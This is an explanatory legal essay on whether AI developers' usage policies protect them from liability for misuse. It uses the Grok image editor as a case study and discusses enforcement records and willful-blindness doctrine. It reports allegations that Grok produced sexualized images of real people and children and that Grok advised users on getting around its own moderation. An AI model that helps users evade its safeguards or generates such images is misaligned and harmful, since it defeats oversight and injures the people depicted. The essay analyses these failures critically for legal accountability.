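# When formal prohibitions should not shield AI developers from liability for foreseeable misuse

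## Usage policies and the legal questions they raise

AI developers publish usage policies, also called acceptable use policies, which typically forbid fraud, harassment, malware, disinformation and many other uses. A model may still perform a forbidden task when a user asks. If a third party is harmed as a result, the developer can cite its policy in its defense, and a court has to decide how much protection the policy gives. American courts have barely begun to address this question. Most of the lawsuits that raise it are undecided, and their allegations are unproven.

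In a lawsuit that began in Illinois in early 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America is suing OpenAI for interference with contract, abuse of process and practising law without a licence. Nippon had settled a dispute with a policyholder, and a court had dismissed her case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026), Nippon alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to try to reopen it, in breach of the settlement. OpenAI's usage policy of January 2025, which Henderson and Lemley (2025) quote in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, barred users from providing tailored legal advice unless a qualified professional had reviewed it. Nippon was not a party to the agreement between OpenAI and the policyholder.

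### What the policies contain

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024, coded them line by line, and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy listed 69 of them, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates listed six. Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, harm to children in 21, and weapons in only seven. All 30 policies had a catch-all clause against content that breaks the law.

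A prohibition binds a user only through a contract or licence, so it matters where the developer puts it. Midjourney and Perplexity wrote theirs into their general terms of service, while Google and OpenAI kept a separate document. Businesses that build products on a model through a programming interface (an API) often have a separate policy to follow, and some negotiate private contracts whose restrictions the public never sees. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, the restrictions are usually in the accompanying licence, as with Meta's Llama models. Developers may also list unsuitable uses in a model card, the technical description that accompanies a release, but a model card is not a contract.

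*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as of November 2025. All six restricted inputs and outputs, but they also made users solely responsible for the outputs and disclaimed any assurance of quality. Writing from the standpoint of EU consumer law, Pandit and colleagues object that users get neither the information nor the control they would need to carry that responsibility. Klyman had made a similar complaint about Meta, whose Llama licences require users to indemnify the company (cover its losses) when a third party sues over their use of the model.

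Much less is public about how developers enforce these policies. In the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policy, and two of ten gave users any justification when they enforced it. Klyman cites these figures in an earlier post, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. By May 2024, 10 of 14 developers disclosed at least some high-level detail about enforcement, and Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Part of that improvement probably reflects a change of method, since companies were asked to submit their own reports for the 2024 index.

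*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the newest edition, scored 13 companies against revised criteria. Every company disclosed its prohibited uses. The average score on usage policies was 69% across five indicators, two of which concern enforcement: the methods a developer uses and statistics on how often it acts. Anthropic earned all five. Meta scored 40%, so it cannot have earned either enforcement indicator, and OpenAI and xAI each scored 60%, so they can have earned at most one. The index measures disclosure, so a company that enforces its policies strictly but publishes nothing about it would still miss both enforcement indicators.

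A court would want evidence of what the developer did to make its prohibition effective, and with what result. Without that evidence, a long list of forbidden uses proves little, because such a list is easy to write. Klyman found that developers of open-weight models prohibited more uses on average than developers of closed ones (24.5 against 20). One explanation Klyman offers is that open-weight developers often cannot enforce the rules against individual users, so adding a rule creates little extra work.

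### Whether the terms would hold up in court

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think many of these terms are hard to enforce. They first ask whether the user agreed to anything. American courts will generally enforce terms that a user had to click to accept, but are much less willing to enforce terms available only through an inconspicuous link. The large services mostly meet that standard. Agreement is harder to establish for open-weight models, because people re-upload them to other sites with the licence altered or missing, and whoever downloads such a copy may not have accepted any terms.

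Under copyright law, an open-weight licence works as conditional permission to copy. A user who breaks the conditions loses that permission, and further copying infringes the developer's copyright. This applies only if the developer owns a copyright in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Henderson and Lemley think it probably does not, because an automated training process, rather than a human, produces those numbers.

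The developer could instead sue for breach of contract under state law, but federal copyright law can block that claim too. It preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that would create a private equivalent of copyright, even over material that copyright doesn't protect. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled on this ground that X Corp., the social media company, could not use state law to stop a firm from scraping and selling public posts. Other courts read preemption more narrowly, and the federal appeals courts are split.

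Among usage terms, a ban on using a model's outputs to build a competing model looks most like a private copyright and is the most likely to be found unenforceable. A ban on impersonating real people or writing malicious code protects privacy or public safety, and Henderson and Lemley expect that courts would enforce some narrow terms of this kind against a user who actually agreed to them. Even then, the developer would have trouble quantifying its damages. It also can't easily treat the breach as hacking, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person with lawful access to a computer does not violate the federal hacking statute just by using that access for a forbidden purpose.

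When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term. xAI did so in July 2026, when it sued a man who had allegedly used its Grok image generator to make child sexual abuse material. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) describes the suit as one of the first of its kind. The case is a favorable test for xAI because the material is illegal whatever the terms say, and the prohibition does not protect a copyright. A win would therefore leave vaguer terms about as doubtful as before.

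For a closed service, these doubts matter less than they might seem. A company that runs the model on its own servers can suspend an account without going to court, as OpenAI did in January 2024 to the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Meta has no account to suspend when someone runs a downloaded Llama model at home. A company running a closed service can also build safeguards, meaning technical or human measures that prevent, detect or stop misuse. But Henderson and Lemley report that developers had built no safeguards for some of the uses they forbade, and that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice that the policies restricted. These findings bear directly on a case like Nippon's.

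### Why the contract does not bind an injured stranger

A contract binds the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley make this point about people who receive a model's outputs second-hand, and it applies equally to people the outputs injure. A woman depicted in a fake nude image, for example, never accepted the developer's cap on damages or its arbitration clause, so the developer cannot enforce either against her.

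An indemnity does not change a plaintiff's position. Suppose she wins a judgment against Meta over something a user did with Llama. The licence may entitle Meta to recover the money from that user, who may be unable to pay, but it does not entitle Meta to withhold payment from her.

Her claim rests instead on tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, and sometimes on a statute. Four concepts recur in such claims.

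- **Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. Courts commonly weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it.
- **Strict product liability** makes the seller of a defective product answer for the harm it causes even if the seller was careful. A dangerous design can be a defect, and plaintiffs often prove one by pointing to a feasible safer design, which brings much of the same evidence into court as a negligence claim. Whether a chatbot counts as a product at all is in dispute.
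- **Secondary liability** is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. It usually takes more than a careless mistake: for instance, that the defendant knew of the wrong and substantially helped, or actively encouraged it.
- **Foreseeability** is a test that appears inside other claims. Misuse is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have anticipated misuse of that kind, even without knowing the particular user or victim. In negligence it helps decide whether the developer owed a duty and whether the harm was too remote. In product liability it helps decide which misuses a maker has to design against.

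A written prohibition can hurt the developer that wrote it by serving as evidence that the misuse was foreseeable. More than 40 of the 127 categories in Klyman's survey concern potentially illegal content, which Klyman takes as a sign that developers see such content as a risk of their own models. A developer that forbids fake nudes of real people will struggle to argue that it never imagined anyone making them. But a catch-all ban on "illegal activity" doesn't show that the developer foresaw any particular misuse, and a court might hesitate to hold a candid policy against a developer if doing so would lead to shorter, vaguer policies.

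### Four jobs for one prohibition

A developer may bring its prohibition into court for four different purposes, and it is easy to run them together.

The most obvious purpose of a usage policy is to give the developer rights against the user. In the Grok suit, KEYT reports, xAI wants a declaration that the user broke its terms, along with unspecified damages. Meanwhile, others are suing xAI, including three Tennessee teenagers and a British member of Parliament who complain of sexual images of themselves (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* places xAI on the other side of the same argument in those courts. Winning against its user would give xAI a claim to that user's money, but it would not settle whether xAI took enough care toward the people in the pictures.

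A prohibition may also be evidence of the developer's intent. A rule against fraud is some sign that the company did not want its customers to commit fraud, though an advertisement promoting that use could easily outweigh it. This evidence matters when a claim depends on the developer's state of mind, as secondary liability claims often do. In a negligence or product liability case, the plaintiff does not have to show that the developer wanted the harm, so proof of good intentions does not defeat the claim.

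To show reasonable care, a developer has to offer more than the text of its policy. A rule is one precaution, and it takes little effort to write. Its weight depends on whether users know about it and what happens to those who break it. In its complaint against a user, xAI says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026. That figure shows xAI took some action, but to judge whether it was enough, a court would also need some idea of how much misuse went undetected and whether a change to the product would have stopped more of it.

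Finally, the developer may argue that the user is to blame because the user broke a promise and harm resulted. If the argument succeeds, it may reduce the developer's share of the damages, or even end its responsibility altogether where the law treats the user's act as a superseding cause. The promise is most directly relevant when the injured person is the user. OpenAI, for example, has raised its terms of use in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. When the injured person is a stranger who promised nothing, the developer has to rely on the user's conduct alone. The argument also depends on the wording of the rule. OpenAI's 2025 policy restricted *providing* tailored legal advice, so a woman who asks a chatbot for help with her own lawsuit could reply that she didn't provide advice to anyone.

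A usage policy can do one of these jobs without doing the others, and evidence that helps with one can hurt with another. A detailed enforcement record, for example, is good evidence of care, but it may also prove that the company knew how often people were misusing its model, which a plaintiff alleging secondary liability would want to show.

A judge, legislator or company lawyer deciding how much weight to give a particular prohibition can therefore start with the facts about its enforcement. They can then ask what the developer knew and whether it avoided finding out, and next whether it promoted the forbidden use or built a product with no substantial lawful use. Some claims may then fail because a statute protects the developer, either on condition that it takes certain steps (a safe harbor) or regardless of its precautions (an immunity). If no such protection applies, the next question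 is whether reasonable care or a safer design would have prevented the misuse, and the last is how much of the blame can be assigned to the user's own breach. Existing statutes and pending bills answer some of these questions in advance, and they differ enough that it is worth testing the competing rules on the same cases before choosing among them.

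## Is the prohibition enforced? The Grok image editor

Developers hold most of the enforcement record, meaning the evidence of how they enforced a ban and what resulted. Outsiders see only the parts that appear in transparency reports, press tests and legal filings until a court orders the company to hand over the rest. Anyone who has to assemble the record can start with six questions.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | How it can mislead |
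|---|---|---|
| What did the written rule forbid? | Every version of the policy, with dates | The company may quote this year's wording for last year's misuse |
| How does the model respond to forbidden requests? | Refusal logs, test results, the model's standing instructions | Testers may try only the crudest requests |
| What does the developer detect? | Audits of random samples of outputs | A count of detected misuse leaves out whatever the detector missed |
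| How fast does the developer act? | Time from the first warning to a suspension, a removal or a change in the product | An average can hide a few very slow cases |
| Do offenders return? | Links between new accounts and suspended users | One person with five accounts can look like five offenders |
| What changed after complaints? | The same test requests, before and after each change | Misuse may fall because public attention moved elsewhere |

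xAI developed Grok, the AI model inside the social network X, which has become an unusually public test of these questions. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. Much of the evidence comes from plaintiffs' complaints, which have not been tested at trial, and most of the rest comes from campaigners, reporters and the company itself.

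### The launch and the first restrictions

According to Virginia, X added Grok's editing tools to the social network in late 2025, letting users have Grok alter a photograph from someone else's post and publish the result there, as reported in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Use rose sharply on 29 December, shortly after Elon Musk announced one-click editing, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026) reports in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*.

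xAI's policy explicitly forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", altering a real person's likeness to show them in a sexual context, and sexualizing children. xAI quoted these clauses in its July 2026 suit against a user, and Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reproduces the passage. The July quotation doesn't establish what the policy contained on 29 December, so a court would want the version in force then.

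X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, eleven days after the surge began, and added technical restrictions on undressing people five days later, on 14 January. It ran Grok on its own service, so it could presumably have responded faster by switching the editor off while its engineers worked on a fix. The January restrictions also had a limit that the written rule lacks. According to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, xAI said it had blocked images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal".

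A paywall reduces the number of people who can request an image, and payment details may help the police identify an offender, but paying customers still receive the same images. Virginia alleges that the paywall let the company profit from images it had failed to stop. Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* reports that a coalition of state attorneys general had already raised this worry and demanded safeguards that did more than put the images behind a paywall. But the attorneys general conceded that xAI's new measures appeared to have reduced the volume of such images, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

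Developers also steer a model with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions sent with every request. Musk posted on 14 January that with adult content enabled, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. If Grok's instructions matched that description, a safeguard failed when Grok produced the pictures of real people. Virginia and Oregon instead allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). Dated copies of the system prompt and the moderation settings would help a court choose between these accounts.

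### Three million images in eleven days

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated how much sexualized material Grok posted on X from 29 December to 8 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok's image feature produced in that period. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualized images of people, which scales up to about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. The researchers also searched the sample for sexualized images of children, using AI to help find them and checking by hand that the person was clearly under 18. They counted 101, which scales up to about 23,000.

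Sampling error would move the larger estimate by only about 1% in either direction. The estimate for children is based on far fewer images, so its range is wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range includes error from the classifier, which scored 95% on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses.

The definition of a sexualized image is a bigger problem for counting violations. An image qualified if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. The researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not tell whether the person pictured had consented or whether the picture was already sexualized before Grok edited it. An adult who asked for an invented woman in a bikini would have added to the 3 million without breaking any of the clauses xAI quoted. Dupré's reference to millions of nonconsensual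 images goes beyond what the Center measured.

The figure for children is closer to a count of violations, because xAI's rule bans sexualizing children regardless of consent. It is not a count of illegal images, however, because the study used the same broad definition and the researchers took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material. The figure may also be too low, since the study covered only images posted to X and not those users kept private.

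The Center also found that nearly 30% of the sexualized images of children were still visible in posts on X a week or more after the researchers identified them. Some images that X had marked as removed were still accessible. If the percentage refers to the 101 images in the sample, about 30 were still visible, which is too few for a precise removal rate but enough to ask why X had not found them.

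### What testers found after January

SpaceX's main defense is that users circumvented its safeguards. X's safety team said on 23 November that the people who tried to make this material had deliberately violated the terms of service, "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Some surely did, but Reuters found in February, after the new restrictions, that Grok still generated sexualized images of people even when the user stated that they had not consented. A user who says this isn't disguising the request. According to Virginia's complaint, the attorney general's investigators also found that Grok's moderation was inconsistent and that Grok itself advised users on getting around it. If Virginia can prove this, the company will have trouble blaming circumvention entirely on users.

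In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the Grok platform. This is evidence about whether images were removed, and the images may have predated the restrictions. According to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026), a September report by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, which is more direct evidence about whether it refuses prohibited requests.

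The company replies that it acted promptly once it saw the misuse and that it keeps testing and adjusting its protections as abusers change tactics. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the company's statement that those protections "are designed to refuse any request" for explicit images of minors or real people. The press tests don't disprove a large improvement. If Grok refused 99 of every 100 forbidden requests, a reporter who tried a few hundred times would still get examples of failures. To measure the improvement, someone would have to send the same set of requests before and after each change and publish both refusal rates. The company should be able to do this fairly easily because it has the old versions and the logs.

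### Suspensions, reports and arrests

xAI's strongest numbers come from its July lawsuit. Alongside the 52,222 suspended accounts, it told the court of 73,604 reports in 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, and of at least 244 arrests that followed. The counts stop in mid-July. The arrests are a real result.

But these counts do not give an enforcement rate. Calculating one requires the total number of violations on the same service over the same period, in the same unit as the violations acted on. xAI gave three counts, each in a different unit, and did not give the corresponding total for any of them.

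The number of suspended accounts doesn't show how many abusive images were made or how many people made them. One plaintiff, a Wyoming woman, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a single photograph of her as a child. Suspending his account would add one to the total. By contrast, KEYT reports that the man xAI sued in July allegedly opened several accounts, so one returning offender could add several suspensions. The Center's figure of 3 million can't serve as the denominator, because it counts images rather than accounts, covers eleven days rather than six months, and includes pictures that broke no rule.

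A high number of reports can also have several causes. US law requires online services to report suspected child sexual exploitation, so the reports show compliance with that law as much as enforcement of a usage policy. Some reports concern attempts, so an effective safeguard can raise the count. Many reports are also mistaken. Amazon's AI services sent NCMEC about 1.1 million reports in 2025. After human review, Amazon concluded that 99.6% were false positives and that 4,376 were confirmed abuse material, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

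xAI had a quality problem of its own. It sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and NCMEC originally found over 90% of them impossible to act on because they contained too little information about the user. This comes from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, which adds that NCMEC met xAI's staff and then had to take the matter to X Corp. before xAI resubmitted the reports. xAI tells it differently. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley on 22 April 2026, its head of government affairs for the Americas, Fernández (2026), wrote that xAI had promptly arranged a meeting and by 10 January had resubmitted fuller reports on 28,255 users.

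NCMEC confirmed in August that xAI's reporting had improved. xAI now supplies subscriber details, includes the text of image requests where relevant, and gives location information in most reports. Judged by the six questions, this is the clearest case of a change after complaints. Fernández told Grassley that every report in 2026 contained the fuller data, but the Wyoming plaintiff alleges that a report that February included only the original, innocent photograph, and that xAI did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and the IP address.

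xAI's own totals don't fit together either. Fernández gave a figure of more than 127,000 reports already made in 2026 by 22 April. The July complaint gave 73,604 for 2026, a smaller number for a longer period. There may be an innocent explanation. The April figure might include resubmitted reports from 2025, or the July figure might cover a narrower category of misuse. Until xAI explains the difference, neither number is a safe basis for a finding about enforcement.

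A court could order an audit to measure how often the policy is enforced. Reviewers would draw a random sample of image requests from a given month, mark the ones that broke the policy in force, and follow each through the company's logs. If 2,000 of 100,000 sampled requests broke the rule, Grok refused 1,700 of them, and the company later detected 60 of the 300 it had fulfilled, the refusal rate would be 85% and the detection rate after a failure 20%. The same logs would show how quickly the company suspended users and whether they came back. Delay could make such an audit harder. xAI told Grassley that it preserves the data behind its reports for 12 months, so material from January 2026 could start to disappear in January 2027 unless the lawsuits oblige the company to keep it.

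### The private lawsuits

More than a dozen people are suing over sexual images that they say Grok made of them as adults or as minors. A proposed class action (a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position) began on 23 January in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports the suit's core allegation that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it instead of building safeguards. Hutchinson's *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (2026) reported in November that other plaintiffs say Grok made naked images from photographs taken in their childhood.

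Some of these cases are held up by disputes over where they should be heard. X's terms send disputes to Texas. In a deepfake suit in San José, xAI argued last summer that three X users had accepted that clause by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts, while their lawyers replied that xAI had not proved they agreed to anything, KQED reports. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in January, and the company almost immediately countersued for breach of the same clause, according to Fortune (2026). Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) records that by 30 April she was asking the Texas court to dismiss the countersuit. The terms of service help the developer a good deal in these disputes, which don't concern whether anyone enforced the ban on undressing people. Forum disputes usually come before the exchange of evidence, so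 they also delay plaintiffs' access to the logs.

In the British suit, brought by the member of Parliament Jess Asato, SpaceX denies the claim and argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy. If a court accepted that argument, the enforcement record would not matter to the privacy claim, because there would have been no breach for the company to prevent.

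### When the ban is a promise of safety

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X Corp. and two SpaceX Super Intelligence companies on 23 November, in state courts in Richmond and Multnomah County. These were the first suits by states over Grok's sexual images, and SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). As of 2 December, both cases were unresolved.

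The states rely on consumer-protection law, which forbids businesses to mislead the public. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented what safeguards they had and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed the risks. On this theory, the wrong would be the company's own statement, so Virginia does not have to show that SpaceX is responsible for what a user did with Grok. The reply that users broke the terms of service therefore largely does not answer the claim. The usage policy may even become evidence against the company, because a woman deciding whether to post a holiday photograph on X might read that the company strictly prohibits undressing real people and conclude that its image editor will block such edits.

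How far a court will accept this depends on the company's wording. "Users may not undress real people" is a rule for users. "We suspend people who do" and "Grok refuses such requests" are factual claims about the company's conduct and its product, and an enforcement record can prove or disprove them. SpaceX can argue that it promises nothing by merely stating a rule, just as a pool owner who puts up a "no diving" sign does not guarantee that nobody will dive. That argument is weaker here because Grok makes the forbidden image itself. When a company bans an image and also controls the system that produces it, the ban comes close to a public statement about what the system will do.

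Public advertising makes the states' task easier because they don't have to rely solely on a policy that few people read. The Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* accuses the company of giving "false reassurances" to millions of Virginians with X accounts that their data and images would be safe. Baltimore had made a similar claim on 24 March under its own consumer ordinance. The city seeks civil penalties and a court order (City of Baltimore, 2026). According to Insurance Journal (2026), its complaint accuses xAI of promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people.

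Deception claims have two weaknesses for policing misuse. First, they protect only people who received the promise, and many victims did not. The teenagers in Tennessee who are suing xAI say that abusers used yearbook and homecoming pictures, and a girl pictured in a yearbook may never have opened an X account. Second, a company can avoid future deception claims by promising less. If SpaceX announced that Grok might undress anyone and that users posted photographs at their own risk, much of the deception case about future conduct would fail, even though the images would be just as harmful.

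Two of Oregon's claims partly address this second problem. Oregon alleges that the companies failed to disclose known, significant defects when people received the product, so a company that said nothing could still be liable. It also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable practice, meaning roughly one so unfair that the law will not tolerate it. That claim doesn't depend on any promise. Oregon is asking a court to interpret a general statute as imposing something close to Minnesota's explicit ban on nudification technology. Fortune (2026) reported in July that xAI is challenging the Minnesota ban.

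The unconscionability claim is probably the harder of the two to win. Oregon's complaint alleges unconscionable "tactics", a word that fits high-pressure selling better than the design of an image editor, and the people the editor harmed were often not the company's customers. Oregon will also need evidence of what safeguards would have been adequate in December 2025, and SpaceX will presumably point to the restrictions it added within weeks. Oregon can respond with the tests from February and September and its attorney general's allegation that the company knowingly designed the product without obviously necessary safeguards.

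The penalties are hard to predict because nobody yet knows what counts as one violation. Virginia can ask for up to $2,500 for each willful violation and Oregon for up to $25,000. If a court counted 100 misleading statements, the maximum would be $250,000 in Virginia and $2.5 million in Oregon, which would be negligible for SpaceX. If it counted a million misled account holders, Virginia's maximum alone would be $2.5 billion. Popular AI reports that Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. Both states also want the company to give up its gains from any violations and want court orders against further ones. SpaceX could obey an order against misleading the public by rewriting its assurances, but an order to provide adequate safeguards would force the court to decide how often Grok may fail.

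## What did the developer know? Willful blindness and aiding another's wrong

The logs that would show how often Grok refused forbidden requests would also show what xAI knew and when. Secondary liability often depends on that knowledge, and a company can forbid fraud while knowing that a customer is committing it.

Suppose a developer's managers read in the news that scammers are using its chatbot to write convincing messages. They now know that some users are misusing it, but not which ones. If a bank then emails the company the scam messages that one account has been sending to pensioners, and an employee reads them, the company knows about a particular user. Suppose instead that nobody reads the bank's email because a manager who has seen several like it has told the team to stop opening them. This deliberate avoidance is called willful blindness, and courts can treat it as knowledge.

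Developers will nearly always have to concede that they were generally aware of misuse, and their own usage policies tend to prove it. Most of the argument is about whether they knew anything more specific or took steps to avoid knowing.

### The copied deep fryer

The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's patent decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, invented a home deep fryer whose outside stayed cool and patented it in the US in 1991. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and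 wrote a letter clearing the design.

A jury found that Pentalpha had induced Sunbeam and other retailers to infringe. Pentalpha argued that it had not known of the patent until SEB sued Sunbeam in 1998. The Supreme Court agreed that inducement requires knowledge that the sales infringe a patent, but it ruled 8–1 that willful blindness was enough. Willful blindness requires that a defendant actually believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

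Pentalpha met both requirements. Its president, John Sham, held numerous US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings, so the missing markings gave him no reason to think the product was unpatented. The Court could think of no motive for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

The Court also separated willful blindness from two lesser kinds of fault. Applied to the scam-writing chatbot, the distinctions look like this.

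| State of mind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant should have known of a substantial, unjustified risk but did not | Nobody at the company considers whether scammers might use the chatbot |
| Recklessness | The defendant knows of such a risk | Managers read that scammers favor the chatbot and change nothing |
| Willful blindness | The defendant believes the fact highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it | A manager is almost sure that one account is running a scam and forbids staff to open its file |
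| Actual knowledge | The defendant knows the fact | An employee opens the file and reads the messages |

The appeals court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk can fall well short of a high probability, and because a company can be indifferent without doing anything to avoid learning the truth. A developer that simply never looks for misuse may therefore be careless, even reckless, without being willfully blind.

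Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge, because a person can think infringement highly probable and still conclude that there is none. He also doubted that people who avoid the truth are always as blameworthy as people who know it, because blame may depend on why they chose not to look. AI developers often have respectable reasons for not looking, so this second objection deserves more weight for them than it got in a patent case about deep fryers.

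### Songs, jewelry and video clips

Courts had applied willful blindness to online services well before 2011. Aimster was a file-sharing service that encrypted its users' transfers, so its operator could not see which songs they copied. When record companies sued, the operator argued that it did not know of any particular infringement. Judge Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, rejected the defense and upheld a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *7th Circuit Affirms Preliminary Injunction Shutting Down Aimster* (2003), the ruling means a service cannot use encryption to escape liability it would otherwise face.

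Besides the encryption, the evidence included Aimster's tutorial, which gave only copyrighted music as examples, and its paid Club Aimster service, which made the most popular copyrighted songs easy to download. Posner noted that encryption also protects privacy and that a provider of encrypted messaging does not become an infringer merely by offering it, but Aimster was also teaching people to unlawfully copy the files it encrypted.

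The jeweler Tiffany had a harder case against eBay, which knew in general that sellers were listing counterfeit Tiffany silver. Roughly three quarters of the items Tiffany bought in tests in 2004 and 2005 were fake, although the trial judge found flaws in how it ran the tests. Judge Sack (2010), writing for the federal appeals court in New York in *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay, Inc*, held that general knowledge was not enough. Tiffany had to show that eBay kept serving sellers after learning which particular listings were counterfeit.

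eBay removed listings that Tiffany reported, usually within a day. The court also rejected the claim of willful blindness, though it warned that a service may not avoid learning of particular sales "by looking the other way", in a passage that the law firm Pattishall (2010) quotes. According to Secondary Trademark Infringement's *Summary and Analysis of Tiffany v. eBay*, the court placed great weight on eBay's substantial spending on detection and removal, which included an automated "fraud engine". eBay's enforcement record helped it here, because it showed a company that was looking for fakes.

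The same court returned to willful blindness in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012). That case concerned a copyright safe harbor that a service can lose if it knows of infringing material and fails to remove it promptly. YouTube employees had estimated that 75–80% of the site's video streams contained copyrighted material. The court held that this estimate could not, on its own, prove knowledge of specific infringing clips. But it revived the lawsuit, partly because of internal messages about clips from particular television shows and football matches. It also ruled that willful blindness toward specific clips could count as knowledge of them. In 2013 the trial judge ruled for YouTube again, finding no evidence that the company had blinded itself to particular infringements.

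General awareness of wrongdoing was usually not enough for liability because a service could not use it to separate the wrongful uses from the lawful ones. If eBay could be liable for knowing only that many Tiffany listings were fake, its one sure way to avoid liability would be to delete them all, including those of people selling their own genuine bracelets. A service that knows a particular listing is fake can remove it and leave the rest alone.

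That reasoning only partly applies to AI. A developer that knows scammers use its chatbot can't ban persuasive emails without hurting honest salespeople. But eBay did not write its sellers' listings, whereas a hosted model processes each request before answering it, which gives the developer a chance to refuse. xAI can refuse a request for Grok to undress a woman in a photograph without shutting down image editing.

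It is less clear that a company knows whatever its model has processed. Courts commonly attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer. A chat that no employee has read is a weaker basis for attributing knowledge to the company, and so is an automated warning in a queue of 100,000 others. A plaintiff would do better to show that an employee saw the warning, or that a manager decided no one should look at it.

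Since the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), knowing that customers infringe is no longer enough to make a service provider liable for contributory copyright infringement. *Aimster* is still useful for deciding what counts as knowledge when another claim requires it.

### Untested models, unread reports and missing logs

If a developer releases an image model without testing whether it will make sexual pictures of real people, the omission alone does not show willful blindness. The team may have been short of time or relied on tests of an earlier version. Testing for some kinds of misuse is also legally risky, because an employee who tries to make a model produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if the attempt succeeds.

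The case changes if an engineer reports that the first few requests got through, and the head of product cancels the full test because the results might come out in a lawsuit. It would also be a bad sign if the company hired outside testers, withheld the feature most likely to cause trouble, and then published their favorable report. Pentalpha similarly withheld important information from its patent lawyer.

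A canceled test, though, would have shown what the model could do, not which users were doing it. A plaintiff can use the cancellation to show that the developer was blind to a defect in its product, which helps in a negligence claim. But to show that the developer knowingly helped a particular stalker, the plaintiff needs evidence about that stalker.

Abuse reports come much closer, because they often name an account and attach the evidence. A developer that reads a report and does nothing has actual knowledge, so willful blindness adds little. Unread reports are harder to judge, because public reporting forms also attract spam, malicious complaints and messages in languages that the staff can't read. A company with 40,000 unread reports and three reviewers may have been negligent in hiring only three, but it has not necessarily tried to avoid the truth. A court would want to know whether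 managers asked for more staff, whether anyone sampled the queue, and whether the company read billing complaints the same day while abuse reports went unread.

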